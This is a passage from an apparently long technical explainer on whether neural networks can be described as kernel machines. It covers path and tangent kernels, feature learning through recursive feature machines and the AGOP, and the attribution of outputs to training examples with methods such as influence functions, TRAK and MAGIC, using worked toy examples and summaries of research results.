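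   dy/dt = Σᵢ eᵢ × (Σⱼ ∂y/∂wⱼ × ∂yᵢ/∂wⱼ)

5. The part in brackets is the dot product of two gradients, which is the tangent kernel Kₜ at time t:
   dy/dt = Σᵢ eᵢ × Kₜ(x, xᵢ)

6. Add up the changes from the start of training to its end at time T:
   y(T) = y(0) + Σᵢ ∫ eᵢ × Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt

7. Write K(x, xᵢ) for the path kernel, ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) dt, then multiply and divide each term by it:
   y(T) = b + Σᵢ aᵢ × K(x, xᵢ)

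In the last line, b is the untrained model's output, y(0). Each coefficient aᵢ is the average of eᵢ over training, with more weight on the moments when the model treated x and xᵢ as similar. The theorem covers differentiable models of any architecture. It is approximate in practice because real training steps are not infinitely small.

Domingos concluded that a network's weights are "effectively a superposition of the training examples", and that knowing this makes deep networks much easier to interpret. Step 2 supports a literal reading of the first claim, because the final parameters equal the starting parameters plus a sum of gradients, each from a training example. On this view, a network stores its training data in its weights and compares a new input with all of it at once.

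### A model with one parameter

The second claim is harder to support, even for a model simple enough to solve by hand. One such model is f(x) = wx, with w starting at 0 and a loss of half the sum of squared errors. Its two training examples are x = 1 and x = 2, both with label 2, so no line through the origin fits both.

The tangent kernel of two inputs is just their product, and it never changes. The slope obeys

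dw/dt = 1 × (2 − w) + 2 × (2 − 2w) = 6 − 5w

so it rises from 0 and settles at 1.2. The two terms in the middle are the contributions of the two examples. Adding each up until time T gives its share of the slope:

share of the example at x = 1: 0.8T + 0.24(1 − e^(−5T))
share of the example at x = 2: −0.8T + 0.96(1 − e^(−5T))

| Training time T | Share of example at x = 1 | Share of example at x = 2 | Slope |
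|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 1.04 | 0.15 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 8.24 | −7.04 | 1.20 |
| 100 | 80.24 | −79.04 | 1.20 |

The model has almost stopped changing by T = 1, but the shares keep growing in opposite directions. At a slope of 1.2, the prediction for x = 1 is 0.8 too low, so that example pushes the slope up at a rate of 0.8. The prediction for x = 2 is 0.4 too high, and this error is multiplied by the input of 2, so that example pushes the slope down at the same rate. The two pushes cancel, but the formula adds each one to its own example's share for as long as training continues.

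Two people could therefore train practically identical models, yet one could report that the example at x = 1 contributed 8.24 and the other that it contributed 80.24. Neither number predicts what would happen without that example, because removing either example changes the errors on the other and so changes its share too. Training only on the example at x = 1 gives a slope of 2, and training only on the other example gives a slope of 1.

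We can also divide the same slope between the examples in more than one way. The textbook formula for the best slope, (1 × 2 + 2 × 2)/(1² + 2²), also gives 1.2. Splitting that sum by example gives shares of 0.4 and 0.8, which don't depend on training time.

The shares stop growing if the model can fit its data. If the label at x = 2 were 4 instead of 2, the slope would settle at 2, both errors would shrink to zero, and the shares would approach 0.4 and 1.6. Many networks are large enough to fit all their training labels, so their shares may stop growing too. But even the shares in this example don't predict the effect of deleting a data point, since training on either point alone would also give a slope of 2.

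### Does the formula describe a kernel machine?

The coefficients are the same for every input in the one-parameter model, but in a network they usually vary with the input x, because each coefficient is an average that depends on how similar x and xᵢ were at each moment of training. Domingos acknowledged that this differs from a typical kernel machine, and that b also depends on the input.

This difference is serious because almost any function can take the form of step 7 if the coefficients can change freely with the input, so we learn very little about a network from the form alone. Step 6 is more informative because it specifies how the errors and similarities combine over time. Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, recommend stopping at step 6 because they find the varying coefficients hard to interpret. They point out that the equation for the network's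 rate of change does have the form of a kernel machine at each moment.

Domingos also offered a version in which every coefficient is −1. It moves the errors into the kernel, so the kernel depends on the training labels and is no longer symmetric in its two inputs. Bell and colleagues describe the original formula as an ensemble of many kernel machines rather than one machine with a single kernel that could be studied.

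Bell and colleagues found a way to combine the ensemble for one common kind of network. If a classifier's outputs are the logarithms of its probabilities, the standard loss pushes up the correct label's output at a constant rate, however well the network is doing, so the coefficients stay fixed. They also set the final layer's parameters to zero at the start, which makes b the same for every input, and replaced the assumption of tiny steps with an exact calculation for steps of any size. They calculated the kernel for small image classifiers and reproduced the networks' outputs to the limits of the computer's precision.

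This answers the objection about the coefficients, but the kernel still depends on the entire path of training. To compare a new input with the training data, the method needs the network's parameters from every step, the gradients of the training examples at each step, and the gradient of the new input at several points within each step. For a network with a billion 16-bit parameters and 100,000 training steps, the saved parameters alone would take up 200 terabytes. The finished network gives the same answer and takes up 2 gigabytes, which is 100,000 times less.

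So the formula, like the code that trained the network, is short to write down but takes a lot of computation to apply. It organises the record of training by training example, which could be useful, but it can't be used to skip the training or predict its outcome.

### Where the kernel helped, and where it didn't

Courtois and colleagues tested whether the kernel could explain small networks. One had 151 parameters and learned to separate points on a circle from points inside a smaller disc. They used the tangent kernel from the end of training to find the 100 training points most similar to a given input. These were much the same as the input's ordinary nearest neighbours, so in this case a reader could guess which points the network treated as similar.

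Another network received rows of 64 digits, all zeros except for two ones, and had to determine whether the middle position lay between the ones. Ordinary nearest neighbours can't solve this task, because two rows at the same distance from an input can have different answers. In a map of the network's gradients, the rows fell into three groups: both ones on the left, both on the right, and one on each side. This suggested that the network had learned the correct rule, and a check of all 2,016 possible rows confirmed it.

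The individual neighbours were less informative than the map. The rows most similar to any given row shared exactly one of its 1s, and Courtois and colleagues found it very hard to work out from this how the network separated the classes. The map helped because it summarised all the examples at once.

The largest experiment used a network that saw the outline of a shape and had to fill it in. A simple method is to go along each row of pixels, count the outline crossings, and fill in the pixels where the count is odd. After the network was trained on 10,000 images, its filled shapes scored 99.80% for overlap with the correct ones. On a much more intricate shape it scored 51%, so it had not learned the simple method.

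Courtois and colleagues take this as support for Domingos, since a model that compares inputs with known examples should fail on an input unlike any of them. The evidence is weak because many kinds of models fail on unfamiliar inputs. The network was also too large for them to compute its kernel, and they had trained it with a more complicated method than the theorem covered. More importantly, the theorem does cover the network that learned the correct rule for rows of digits, so a network with a kernel formula can still learn a general method, though we can't tell from the formula alone which networks will.

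In a simpler case, the kernel explains why a network does worse on new inputs. Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, trained a network with six hidden units to reproduce the line y = 2x + 1 from inputs between 0 and 1.98. In one version, they set one unit to switch on only for inputs above 2. No training example activated that unit, so its parameters still had their arbitrary starting values when larger inputs switched it on. The network's error on new inputs stayed higher than when all six units took part in training. In terms of the kernel, part of the gradient for a large input has no counterpart in the gradient of any training example, so training can't correct that unit's output.

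### Extending the formula to real training methods

Domingos's main proof assumes that training uses all the data at every step. Most networks instead train on small random batches, using stochastic gradient descent or a variant of it. Adam, a common variant, keeps a running average of past gradients and adjusts the step size for each parameter. Guo and colleagues extended the theorem to stochastic gradient descent, Adam and two other variants.

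The formula keeps its general form, but the measure of similarity depends on the training method. Methods with momentum carry part of each step over into the next, so an example's influence continues into later steps and gradually fades. Adam does this too, and it also gives less weight to parameters whose gradients have been large or erratic. The remaining error is proportional to the learning rate, which sets the size of each step, or for Adam, to the square root of the learning rate.

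The proofs of these results require smooth functions, which excludes units that replace negative totals with zero, except in regions of the parameters where no unit switches on or off. The results also describe the average output over all the random batches that training might have used, but anyone explaining a particular network has the result of only one sequence of batches.

*Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (Guo, He and Morel, June 2026) gives a more accurate version. It adds a second kernel, which compares gradients while giving more weight to directions in which the loss curves steeply. When batches are chosen at random, it also adds a term for the resulting noise.

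They tested the formula on a small network with 20 training examples, using all the data at each step. The formula's error shrank in proportion to the learning rate when it included only the original path kernel. Adding the curvature kernel made the error shrink with the square of the learning rate, so halving the learning rate cut the error to about a quarter. The results with random batches followed the same pattern more roughly.

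Another of their experiments shows how far a single network can be from the average. They trained a classifier 20 times from the same starting parameters, changing only the order of the random batches, and repeated this with different batch sizes. With batches of four examples, the final outputs varied considerably, especially for inputs near the boundary between the classes. The variation fell steadily as the batches grew and almost vanished when each batch contained all 800 examples.

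The extra accuracy makes the formula longer and no easier to read. The noise term depends on how sharply the output for the input curves as the parameters change, so a small part of the prediction doesn't come from comparing the input with particular training examples.

### The right space for comparing examples

The best defence of the formula is that it identifies the right measure of similarity, even if nobody can use it to predict an output without a lot of compute. Anyone who explains a network's answer by pointing to similar training examples has to choose how to measure similarity. Domingos argued that path kernels determine "what the exact space for these comparisons should be".

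Distances between a network's internal representations depend on which layer someone picks. The path kernel would solve this problem. It doesn't require choosing a layer, because it follows from how training on each example affected the output.

The kernel can also find similarities that ordinary distance misses. The peaks of a wave may be far apart, yet the kernel of a network that has learned the wave may rate them as similar. Guo and colleagues trained a network on a function that jumps between two values at regular intervals. Points just on either side of a jump were close together on the line but far apart when measured by the network's gradients. In a two-class task, an input's 100 nearest training points by ordinary distance came from both classes. By the end of training, most of its 100 nearest points under the kernel shared its label.

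That last result is less impressive than it sounds, since we would expect a network that has learned to separate two classes to treat members of the same class alike. Both comparisons also used the tangent kernel at one moment, which takes much less computation than the path kernel but is not the measure the theorem identifies.

Even with the exact measure, people couldn't tell why two examples match, because the space has one dimension for every parameter. KNN has much the same problem when a neural network measures the distances. Unlike KNN's neighbours, the matching examples also don't show what would happen if one of them were missing. Finding out requires retraining the network without that example or finding a reliable way to estimate the result.

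## How far does the kernel description hold once a network learns its own features?

A fixed kernel describes a network well only if training barely changes the network's gradients. On large datasets, the best networks change a lot during training, so a kernel computed before training predicts badly. A kernel computed from the trained network can do much better, but it requires training the network first. A description as useful as the one for k-nearest neighbours (KNN) would have to explain how the network came to treat some inputs as similar.

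### Lazy and rich training

A model with only two parameters, u and v, is enough to show the difference:

f(x) = uvx

The gradient has two entries, vx for a change in u and ux for a change in v, so the dot product that gives the tangent kernel is:

K(x, x′) = (u² + v²)xx′

Suppose a slope of 1 fits the data. If both parameters start at 0.1, they grow together until each reaches 1, and the factor u² + v² rises from 0.02 to 2. If u starts at 10 and v at 0, v only has to reach about 0.1, because u multiplies it by 10. The factor moves only from 100 to about 100.02. Researchers call training "lazy" when the kernel stays nearly fixed, as in the second case, and "rich" when it changes substantially, as in the first.

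In this model the kernel grows without changing which inputs are similar. With a second input variable, the similarities can change too. One example is f(x) = v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂), where the correct answer is x₁ and the two variables vary independently around zero. If u₁ and u₂ start at 0, both variables have the same weight in the kernel at first. When v starts at 0.1, x₁ has about twice the weight of x₂ by the end of training. When v starts at 10, the network learns the same function, but the two weights in the kernel stay almost equal.

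In larger networks, multiplying the output by a constant can switch between the two kinds of training. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) repeats an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden units learns to imitate one with three. When the output was multiplied by 0.1, the parameters of the 200 units grew and gathered around the three directions that the smaller network used. When it was multiplied by 30, the parameters hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

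Infinite width alone doesn't make a network lazy. The proof that the kernel stays fixed also relies on dividing the sum over n hidden units by √n. Dividing by n instead makes the parameters move further, and infinitely wide networks then learn features. Simon and colleagues take this as a sign that the fixed-kernel limit is the wrong one to study.

### How much worse are fixed kernels?

Fixed kernels classify the small photographs of CIFAR-10 less accurately than trained networks do. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019) reports a fixed kernel that was 6% less accurate than the matching finite network, even when the network was trained without batch normalisation, a standard training aid. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples* (March 2023), Adlam, Lee and colleagues reached 91.2% accuracy by expanding the training set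 20-fold with altered copies of the images. This was then the record for a method that used only a kernel, but trained networks had passed 95% several years earlier.

With very little data, a fixed kernel can instead outperform a trained network. In *Harnessing the Power of Infinitely Wide Deep Nets on Small-data Tasks* (Arora, Salakhutdinov and colleagues, 2019), a fixed kernel beat a standard image network by 1% to 3% when trained on 10 to 640 CIFAR-10 photographs.

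*Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) examines how much training data a network needs before it outperforms its own starting kernel. On CIFAR-10 the two did about equally well up to roughly 10,000 training images. On artificial tasks whose answers build up in steps, like x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the network outperformed the kernel after about 1,000 examples, and its error eventually became orders of magnitude smaller. A network that has learned that x₁ matters can use this to find x₂, whereas a fixed kernel can't change how it compares inputs. So for large datasets, a fixed kernel is a short description of a different and usually worse model than the trained network.

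### Computing the kernel after training

The obvious remedy is to train the network and then compute its tangent kernel from the final parameters. In *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels* (October 2026), Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta tried this on superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance below a certain temperature. Their network predicts that temperature, in kelvins (K), from the elements in a compound and their proportions.

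| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Trained network | 2.11K |
| Regression with the trained network's kernel | 2.24K |
| Regression with the untrained network's kernel | 21.7K |

The average temperature was about 17.5K, so predicting 0K for every compound would have beaten the untrained kernel. The trained kernel almost matched the network, which suggests that it captures most of what the network learned. The table compares only average errors, though, and two models with similar averages can make different predictions for particular compounds.

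Some of the similarities made sense to physicists. One compound of cerium, cobalt and indium was close to a compound of ytterbium, rhodium and silicon. They share no elements, but electrons in both behave as if they were unusually heavy, and nobody had given the network this fact. When Kaplan and colleagues sorted the compounds into eight groups by kernel distance, several groups matched known families, such as the copper-based and iron-based superconductors. Other groups were hard to label. The groups scored between 0.14 and 0.45 on a standard measure of how well separated they are, where 1 is best.

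A compound's nearest neighbours predict its temperature poorly. Compounds at almost no distance from a well-known high-temperature superconductor could differ from it in temperature by about 20K, nearly ten times the network's average error. Kernel regression predicts much better because it draws on the whole training set. A reader who saw only the nearest compounds, as with KNN, would learn something about the chemistry but could not work out the temperature.

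### Fine-tuning a language model

A network that already has useful features may not need to change them much. Once f(x) = uvx reaches u = v = 1, retraining it to a slope of 1.02 raises the factor u² + v² only from 2 to 2.04. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model a little further on a new task, might be nearly lazy for the same reason.

*A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) tested the kernel description on 14 language tasks with few training examples. Fine-tuning often behaved like regression with a fixed kernel if each example came with a meaningful prompt, such as "It was ___" added after a film review. Some tasks did not show this behaviour, and all the experiments used one model that fills in missing words.

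*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) keeps a model close to kernel regression by adding a penalty for moving the parameters away from their pretrained values. It proves that a penalty of strength λ limits this movement to a distance proportional to 1/λ, however long training lasts. Without the penalty, the proven limit grows with training time. A stronger penalty keeps the model closer to kernel regression, but one that is too strong stops it from learning the task well.

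These results explain only what fine-tuning adds. The kernel is computed from the pretrained network's gradients, so the similarities it measures between inputs depend on everything the network had already learned.

### More change doesn't mean better features

The amount by which a kernel changes is an unreliable measure of how much a network has learned. Göring and colleagues trained networks on correct labels and on randomly shuffled ones, which leave nothing to learn except the individual examples. On CIFAR-10, the amount of change did not distinguish the two. On the artificial tasks, the kernel changed more with correct labels once there were about 3,000 examples. But that difference vanished when they multiplied the network's output by 100, even though its error on new inputs stayed about the same.

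They conclude that existing theories measure the strength of feature learning but not the quality of the features. Strength and quality can differ. In the model with two inputs, for example, both starting points lead to the same function, but only one changes the balance of the kernel. To understand a network, we need to know which features it learned.

### A recipe for learning features

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, proposed a simple answer: networks learn to emphasise the directions in their input that most affect their output. They turned this idea into an algorithm called the recursive feature machine (RFM), which works as follows:

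1. Start with the ordinary distance between inputs.
2. Fit a kernel machine f to the training data.
3. Measure how strongly f responds, on average, to changes in each direction of its input.
4. Redefine the distance so that directions with a strong response count for more, and return to step 2.

The formulas are:

squared distance between x and z = (x − z)ᵀM(x − z)

K(x, z) = e^(−γ × distance)

M = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

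M is a square table with one row and one column for each input feature. It starts with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, which gives the ordinary distance. The number γ sets how quickly similarity falls as distance grows. The gradient ∇f(xᵢ) lists how much the output changes with each input feature, unlike the gradients in the tangent kernel, which are taken with respect to the parameters. The last formula, called the average gradient outer product (AGOP), multiplies every pair of entries in this gradient and averages the results over the n training examples.

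Suppose the jacket shop from earlier uses this, and its fitted model recommends a jacket half a centimetre longer for every extra centimetre of height, whatever the customer's weight. The entry of M for height is then 0.5², or 0.25, and the others are zero, so the new distance is half the difference in height. The 1.80 m customer is now at a distance of 1 from the 1.78 m customer and 10 from the 1.60 m customer. If height were in metres, the gradient would be 100 times larger and the differences 100 times smaller, so the distances would be the same. The units still affect the first fit, before M has changed.

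Radhakrishnan and colleagues compared RFM with other methods on 121 datasets that come as tables of measurements:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| RFM | 85.4% |
| The same kernel without feature learning | 83.8% |
| Fixed neural tangent kernel | 82.7% |
| Neural network | 79.4% |

Learning the distance added 1.6 percentage points. Both fixed kernels also beat the neural network, so the advantage of trained networks on photographs does not carry over to every kind of data.

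### Do neural networks follow the same recipe?

A network's first layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, W. After this step, the squared distance between two inputs x and z is (x − z)ᵀWᵀW(x − z), so WᵀW plays the same role as M. Radhakrishnan and colleagues conjectured that training makes WᵀW proportional to the AGOP, and that the same holds in every later layer if the gradient is taken with respect to that layer's input. They call this the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess about the form of a solution).

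They tested it on networks with five hidden layers, trained on the same 121 datasets. The median correlation between the two tables was above 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match.

The AGOP can also show what a network relies on. One network could tell with 90.8% accuracy whether people in photographs were wearing lipstick, but both its weights and its AGOP highlighted the eyes. Giving everyone in the test photographs the same lips lowered its accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, while giving them the same eyes lowered it by 27.2. Someone who has seen the highlighted pixels can therefore predict which changes to a photograph will matter.

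### Stripes in clock arithmetic

The neatest description from this work concerns addition on a clock with 61 hours. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained RFM on a random selection of the possible sums. It fitted those sums perfectly in every round, but for about the first eight rounds it got almost none of the others right. Then its accuracy on the others quickly rose to 100%. Each round refitted the same kind of model to the same data, so the improvement must have come from the changes in the distance.

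Each number enters the model as a row of 61 digits, with a 1 in that number's position and zeros elsewhere. In the finished M, the block that relates the first number's positions to the second's has a striped pattern. Each row repeats the one above it, shifted one place along, so a single row of 61 values determines all 3,721 entries.

Those values hardly matter. Mallinar and colleagues made striped tables from random numbers, and an ordinary kernel machine using them learned to add even better than RFM did. The description is short, and anyone can use it, because building the stripes is enough to make the method work.

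Neural networks trained on the same problems developed the same stripes. The correlation between WᵀW and the square root of the AGOP ranged from 0.92 to 0.96 across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Mallinar and colleagues also proved that a kernel machine with suitable striped tables subtracts using what amounts to the "clock" algorithm found earlier in neural networks. The proof assumes that the machine trains on every possible problem and has a separate table for each possible answer, so it doesn't fully explain the RFM in the experiments.

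For multiplication and division, the stripes appear only after someone reorders the rows and columns by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. The description is almost as short as before, but a person who didn't know this number theory would see no obvious pattern in the table.

### Where the ansatz fails

*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proved the ansatz for linear networks whose layers start out suitably balanced. With L layers, WᵀW equals the AGOP raised to the power 1/L. For example, the two-layer network f(x) = uvx has an AGOP of (uv)². If u and v start out equal, they stay equal throughout training, so the square root of the AGOP is u², which equals WᵀW.

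They also found a simple nonlinear network for which the ansatz fails. It has one unit for x₁ and another for x₂, each of which replaces negative inputs with zero, and it adds the results. Because no unit combines the inputs, WᵀW has zeros off the diagonal. The AGOP has 1/2 on the diagonal and 1/4 off it, because each input affects the output half the time and both do so together a quarter of the time. No power of the AGOP is proportional to WᵀW. Adding a third unit that has no effect on the output can restore the match, so whether the ansatz holds depends partly on details of the weights that don't change what the network computes.

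Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, replaced the guess with a formula they could derive:

WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σᵢ gᵢhᵢᵀ

Here hᵢ is the layer's input for training example i, gᵢ is the gradient of that example's loss with respect to hᵢ, and λ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Once training has settled, the updates to W from the data and from weight decay cancel, and multiplying both by Wᵀ gives the formula. Unlike the path kernel, the formula can be computed from the finished network and the training data alone. But it doesn't hold during most of training or for networks trained without weight decay.

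A task designed to separate the two formulas had four inputs and the answer 0.02x₁x₂ + x₃x₄. All but about one in 100,000 examples were the point (1, 1, 0, 0). Near that point only x₁ and x₂ affect the answer, so the AGOP emphasises them. The network's weights mostly emphasise x₃ and x₄, whose product counts 50 times as much in the rare examples. The AGOP's similarity to WᵀW was below 0.068, while the new formula's was 0.994.

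Such cases seem to be unusual. When Boix-Adsera and colleagues used their formula in place of the AGOP inside RFM, average accuracy on 120 tabular datasets was almost identical (85.2% against 85.1%). Their explanation is that, for a common family of kernels, both formulas sum over pairs of training examples and give a pair more weight when its two examples are similar.

Researchers have not settled on one algorithm to describe feature learning. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) proposes an alternative that uses the labels to select features directly, before fitting any model. *K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) modifies RFM to close a gap with neural networks on mathematical tasks with corrupted data. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) studies the simplest, linear version of RFM, where each round is easier to analyze mathematically.

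### Can people read the learned distance?

How readable M is depends on what the input features are and how many there are. The 121 tabular datasets had about 29 features on average, so a person could read the diagonal of M as a list of which features matter. A colour photograph of 96 by 96 pixels has 27,648 values, so M has more than 760 million entries. The lipstick example was readable because the researchers drew the diagonal as a picture, but the diagonal leaves out everything M contains about combinations of pixels.

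A distance is easiest to interpret when it has only one weight for each feature. *Iteratively reweighted kernel machines efficiently learn sparse functions* (2025) proves that a kernel method with such a distance can learn functions that build up in steps, an ability that many researchers had thought unique to neural networks.

More flexible versions of RFM are harder to interpret. An ordinary RFM uses one matrix M for all the data, although a feature may matter only when another feature is high. *xRFM* (2025) uses a tree to divide the data and learns a separate distance for each part, so the reader has several matrices to compare. RFM also learns only the equivalent of a network's first layer. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) describes a deeper version, which puts the reweighted inputs through a random nonlinear function and repeats the process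 on the result. After the first layer, this version reweights random mixtures of features, which are harder to interpret than the original named features.

People can sometimes use labels to name the features a network learns. *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025) applies RFM to the internal states of language models, using labelled examples of a concept. The direction that most affects the fitted RFM's output then represents that concept. People can't read the numbers in the direction, but they know what it represents because they chose the labels.

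Even when its distance is readable, RFM is harder to use than KNN. Removing one training example changes M as well as the coefficients, so finding the effect requires rerunning the whole procedure. Clock arithmetic is easier to predict because the stripes point to an algorithm, and anyone who knows the algorithm can work out a new sum without the training examples.

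## Can the training examples behind a network's answer be found and checked?

Researchers can often find and check the training examples behind a single answer. The best method from 2025 predicts almost exactly how an output would change if you removed a random 1% of the training data and retrained the network. But researchers have shown this only for small networks and for the fine-tuning of somewhat larger ones. For the original training of a large language model, they have only rough estimates, which suggest that a typical answer depends a little on each of many documents.

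### What the estimates should match

In k-nearest neighbours (KNN), anyone can read off the responsible examples. For a network, the usual definition of an example's effect is the difference it makes to retraining:

effect of example i = output after training on everything − output after training on everything except i

In the earlier one-parameter model, f(x) = wx, training on x = 1 and x = 2, both with label 2, gave a slope of 1.2. Removing the first example would make the slope 1, so its effect is 0.2. Removing the second would make the slope 2, so its effect is −0.8. These effects converge as training continues, unlike the two examples' path-kernel shares.

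Retraining once per example is impractical for large datasets, so researchers estimate the effects instead.

### Influence functions

An influence function starts from a tiny change in how much one example counts in the training loss. It calculates how fast the output responds, then assumes that the output would keep changing at that rate until the example no longer counted at all. The formula is:

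influence of example i = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇Lᵢ

Here ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the parameters, and ∇f is the gradient of the output. H is the Hessian, a table of how sharply the total training loss curves in each direction. Parameters move less in directions where the loss curves sharply, and multiplying by the inverse of H accounts for this.

In the one-parameter model, each of these is a single number. For the input x = 1, ∇f is 1 and H is 1² + 2² = 5. The two loss gradients are −0.8 and 0.8, so the influences are 0.16 and −0.16. The first is close to the true effect of 0.2. The second is a fifth of the true effect of −0.8, because the example at x = 2 accounts for four-fifths of the curvature and the formula doesn't adjust the curvature when that example is removed. In a dataset of a million examples, a single example rarely accounts for so much of the curvature.

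Deep networks cause a more serious problem, because the formula assumes that training has reached a unique lowest point. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, point out that large networks often have many equally good solutions and that people usually stop training early. The formula then estimates how the finished model would change if the example had more weight and the model stayed close to its current parameters and outputs. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) describes the same mismatch between this local change and the effect of retraining, which can change the whole model.

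The Hessian is also enormous. It has a billion billion entries for a network with a billion parameters, so Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the network's layers as independent of one another.

### Replacing the network with a simpler model

*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) first simplifies the network and then calculates the effects of training examples. It treats the output as linear in the parameters near their final values. This turns a classifier into a logistic regression whose inputs are the network's gradients, and statisticians already had a good formula for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression. TRAK also compresses each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, averages the results over several networks trained on random subsets of the data, and sets the smallest estimated effects to zero.

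The linear step amounts to using the trained network's tangent kernel. According to *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026), this step introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Compressing the gradients too far can make the two indistinguishable. The proofs cover only models with fewer parameters than training examples, which leaves out many networks.

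A kernel surrogate is a kernel machine that imitates a trained network. In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) built surrogates from approximations of the tangent kernel. Each training example contributes its coefficient times its similarity to the input, plus an equal share of the constant, so the contributions add up exactly to the surrogate's output. They tested how well each surrogate imitated its network by comparing how the two ranked inputs by the probability assigned to the correct class. The rankings were consistently correlated for image and language classifiers.

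This looks very much like KNN, but the contributions don't predict what happens when someone removes an example. In the earlier kernel machine with two training examples, the second contributed −0.6 to an output of 2.6. Removing it lowers the output to 2.4, instead of raising it by 0.6 to 3.2, because the first example's coefficient changes too.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

Park and colleagues proposed a test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), that works for almost any attribution method:

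1. Remove a random set of training examples and retrain the model.
2. Record the output of interest, such as the loss on one test image.
3. Predict the same output by adding up the method's scores for the examples that remain.
4. Repeat this for a hundred or more random sets, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs.

A score of 1 means the method ranked all the retrained models correctly, and 0 means its predictions were unrelated to the results.

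The most accurate early method, datamodels, fits its scores to the results of thousands of retrained networks. Park and colleagues found that TRAK could do about as well with less than a hundredth of the computation on average. Influence functions and similarity between internal representations did much worse.

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, found a way to calculate the influence function exactly for deep networks. Training is a long series of calculations, so they work backwards from the final output through every step, adding up how much each example's weight affected that output. One backward pass gives the influence of every training example on one output. The method needs no Hessian and doesn't assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss.

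Two other teams have since tested MAGIC, in *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026). In this table, the scores from Ilyas and Engstrom and from Chen and colleagues are for removing 1% of the data.

| Tested by | Model | MAGIC | Older methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and Engstrom | ResNet-9, an image classifier | 0.96 | 0.25 |
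| Ilyas and Engstrom | Gemma-2B, fine-tuned to follow instructions | 0.97 | No better than guessing |
| Quirke and colleagues | GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text | 0.98 | 0.18 to 0.39 |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-9 with 10 million parameters | 0.91 | Not tested |
| Chen and colleagues | Language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on children's stories | 0.995 | Not tested |

The gap is large enough to show that MAGIC is clearly better at this task, but the task also suits it, because Ilyas and Engstrom kept the starting parameters and the order of the data the same in every retraining. TRAK averages over several networks and is meant to predict the average result. When Park and colleagues tested TRAK, they removed half the data and averaged five retrained networks for each subset.

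MAGIC also becomes less accurate as more data is removed. For Chen and colleagues' image classifier, the score fell to 0.78 when they removed 5% of the data. The method requires training to be "smooth", meaning that small changes in the data's weights have predictable effects, and many standard training methods aren't smooth. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps before the analysis starts, but then MAGIC can't account for the data used in those steps.

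Explaining one output with MAGIC takes three to five times as much computing time as training the model, or about 15 minutes on one data-centre processor for the small image classifier. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower for a single output, but their computing time stays roughly constant as the number of outputs grows, while MAGIC's rises in proportion. Chen and colleagues tried to share the computation across outputs by running backward passes on combinations of them. With 100 passes for 500 outputs, the score was 0.45 for the image classifier and 0.55 for the language model.

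### What random removals can miss

The LDS assumes that the effects of individual examples add up, but often they don't. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives an example with four groups of training data. The model succeeds if it has at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4. Removing groups 1 and 3 does no harm, but removing 1 and 2 makes it fail. All four groups play the same role, so they should have equal scores, which means the total score is the same for both removals.

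Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, notes that removing training examples at random is unlikely to take out many closely related ones at once. But an artist checking whether a model copied their work needs to know what would happen if all of that work were removed. Gunn's method stores extra information during training to capture joint effects. Gunn proves that the method's error can be made arbitrarily small if the output isn't too sensitive to changes in the data. Cutting the error to a tenth takes roughly a hundred times as much computation and storage. So far, Gunn has tested the sensitivity assumption only on a minimal language model.

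Quirke and colleagues did test a targeted removal. They fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on 130 million tokens, mostly about biosecurity, and used MAGIC to find the tokens that most helped it on a biosecurity test. Retraining without the top 10% of tokens raised the model's loss on the test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed. So MAGIC had found text that mattered, although this doesn't show that its ranking within the top 10% was right.

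### What large language models draw on

Retraining a large language model hundreds of times to calculate a linear datamodeling score (LDS) is impractical. Even ranking all of its training data for one question takes about as much computation as training the model, so researchers rank only samples of the data, using approximate influence functions.

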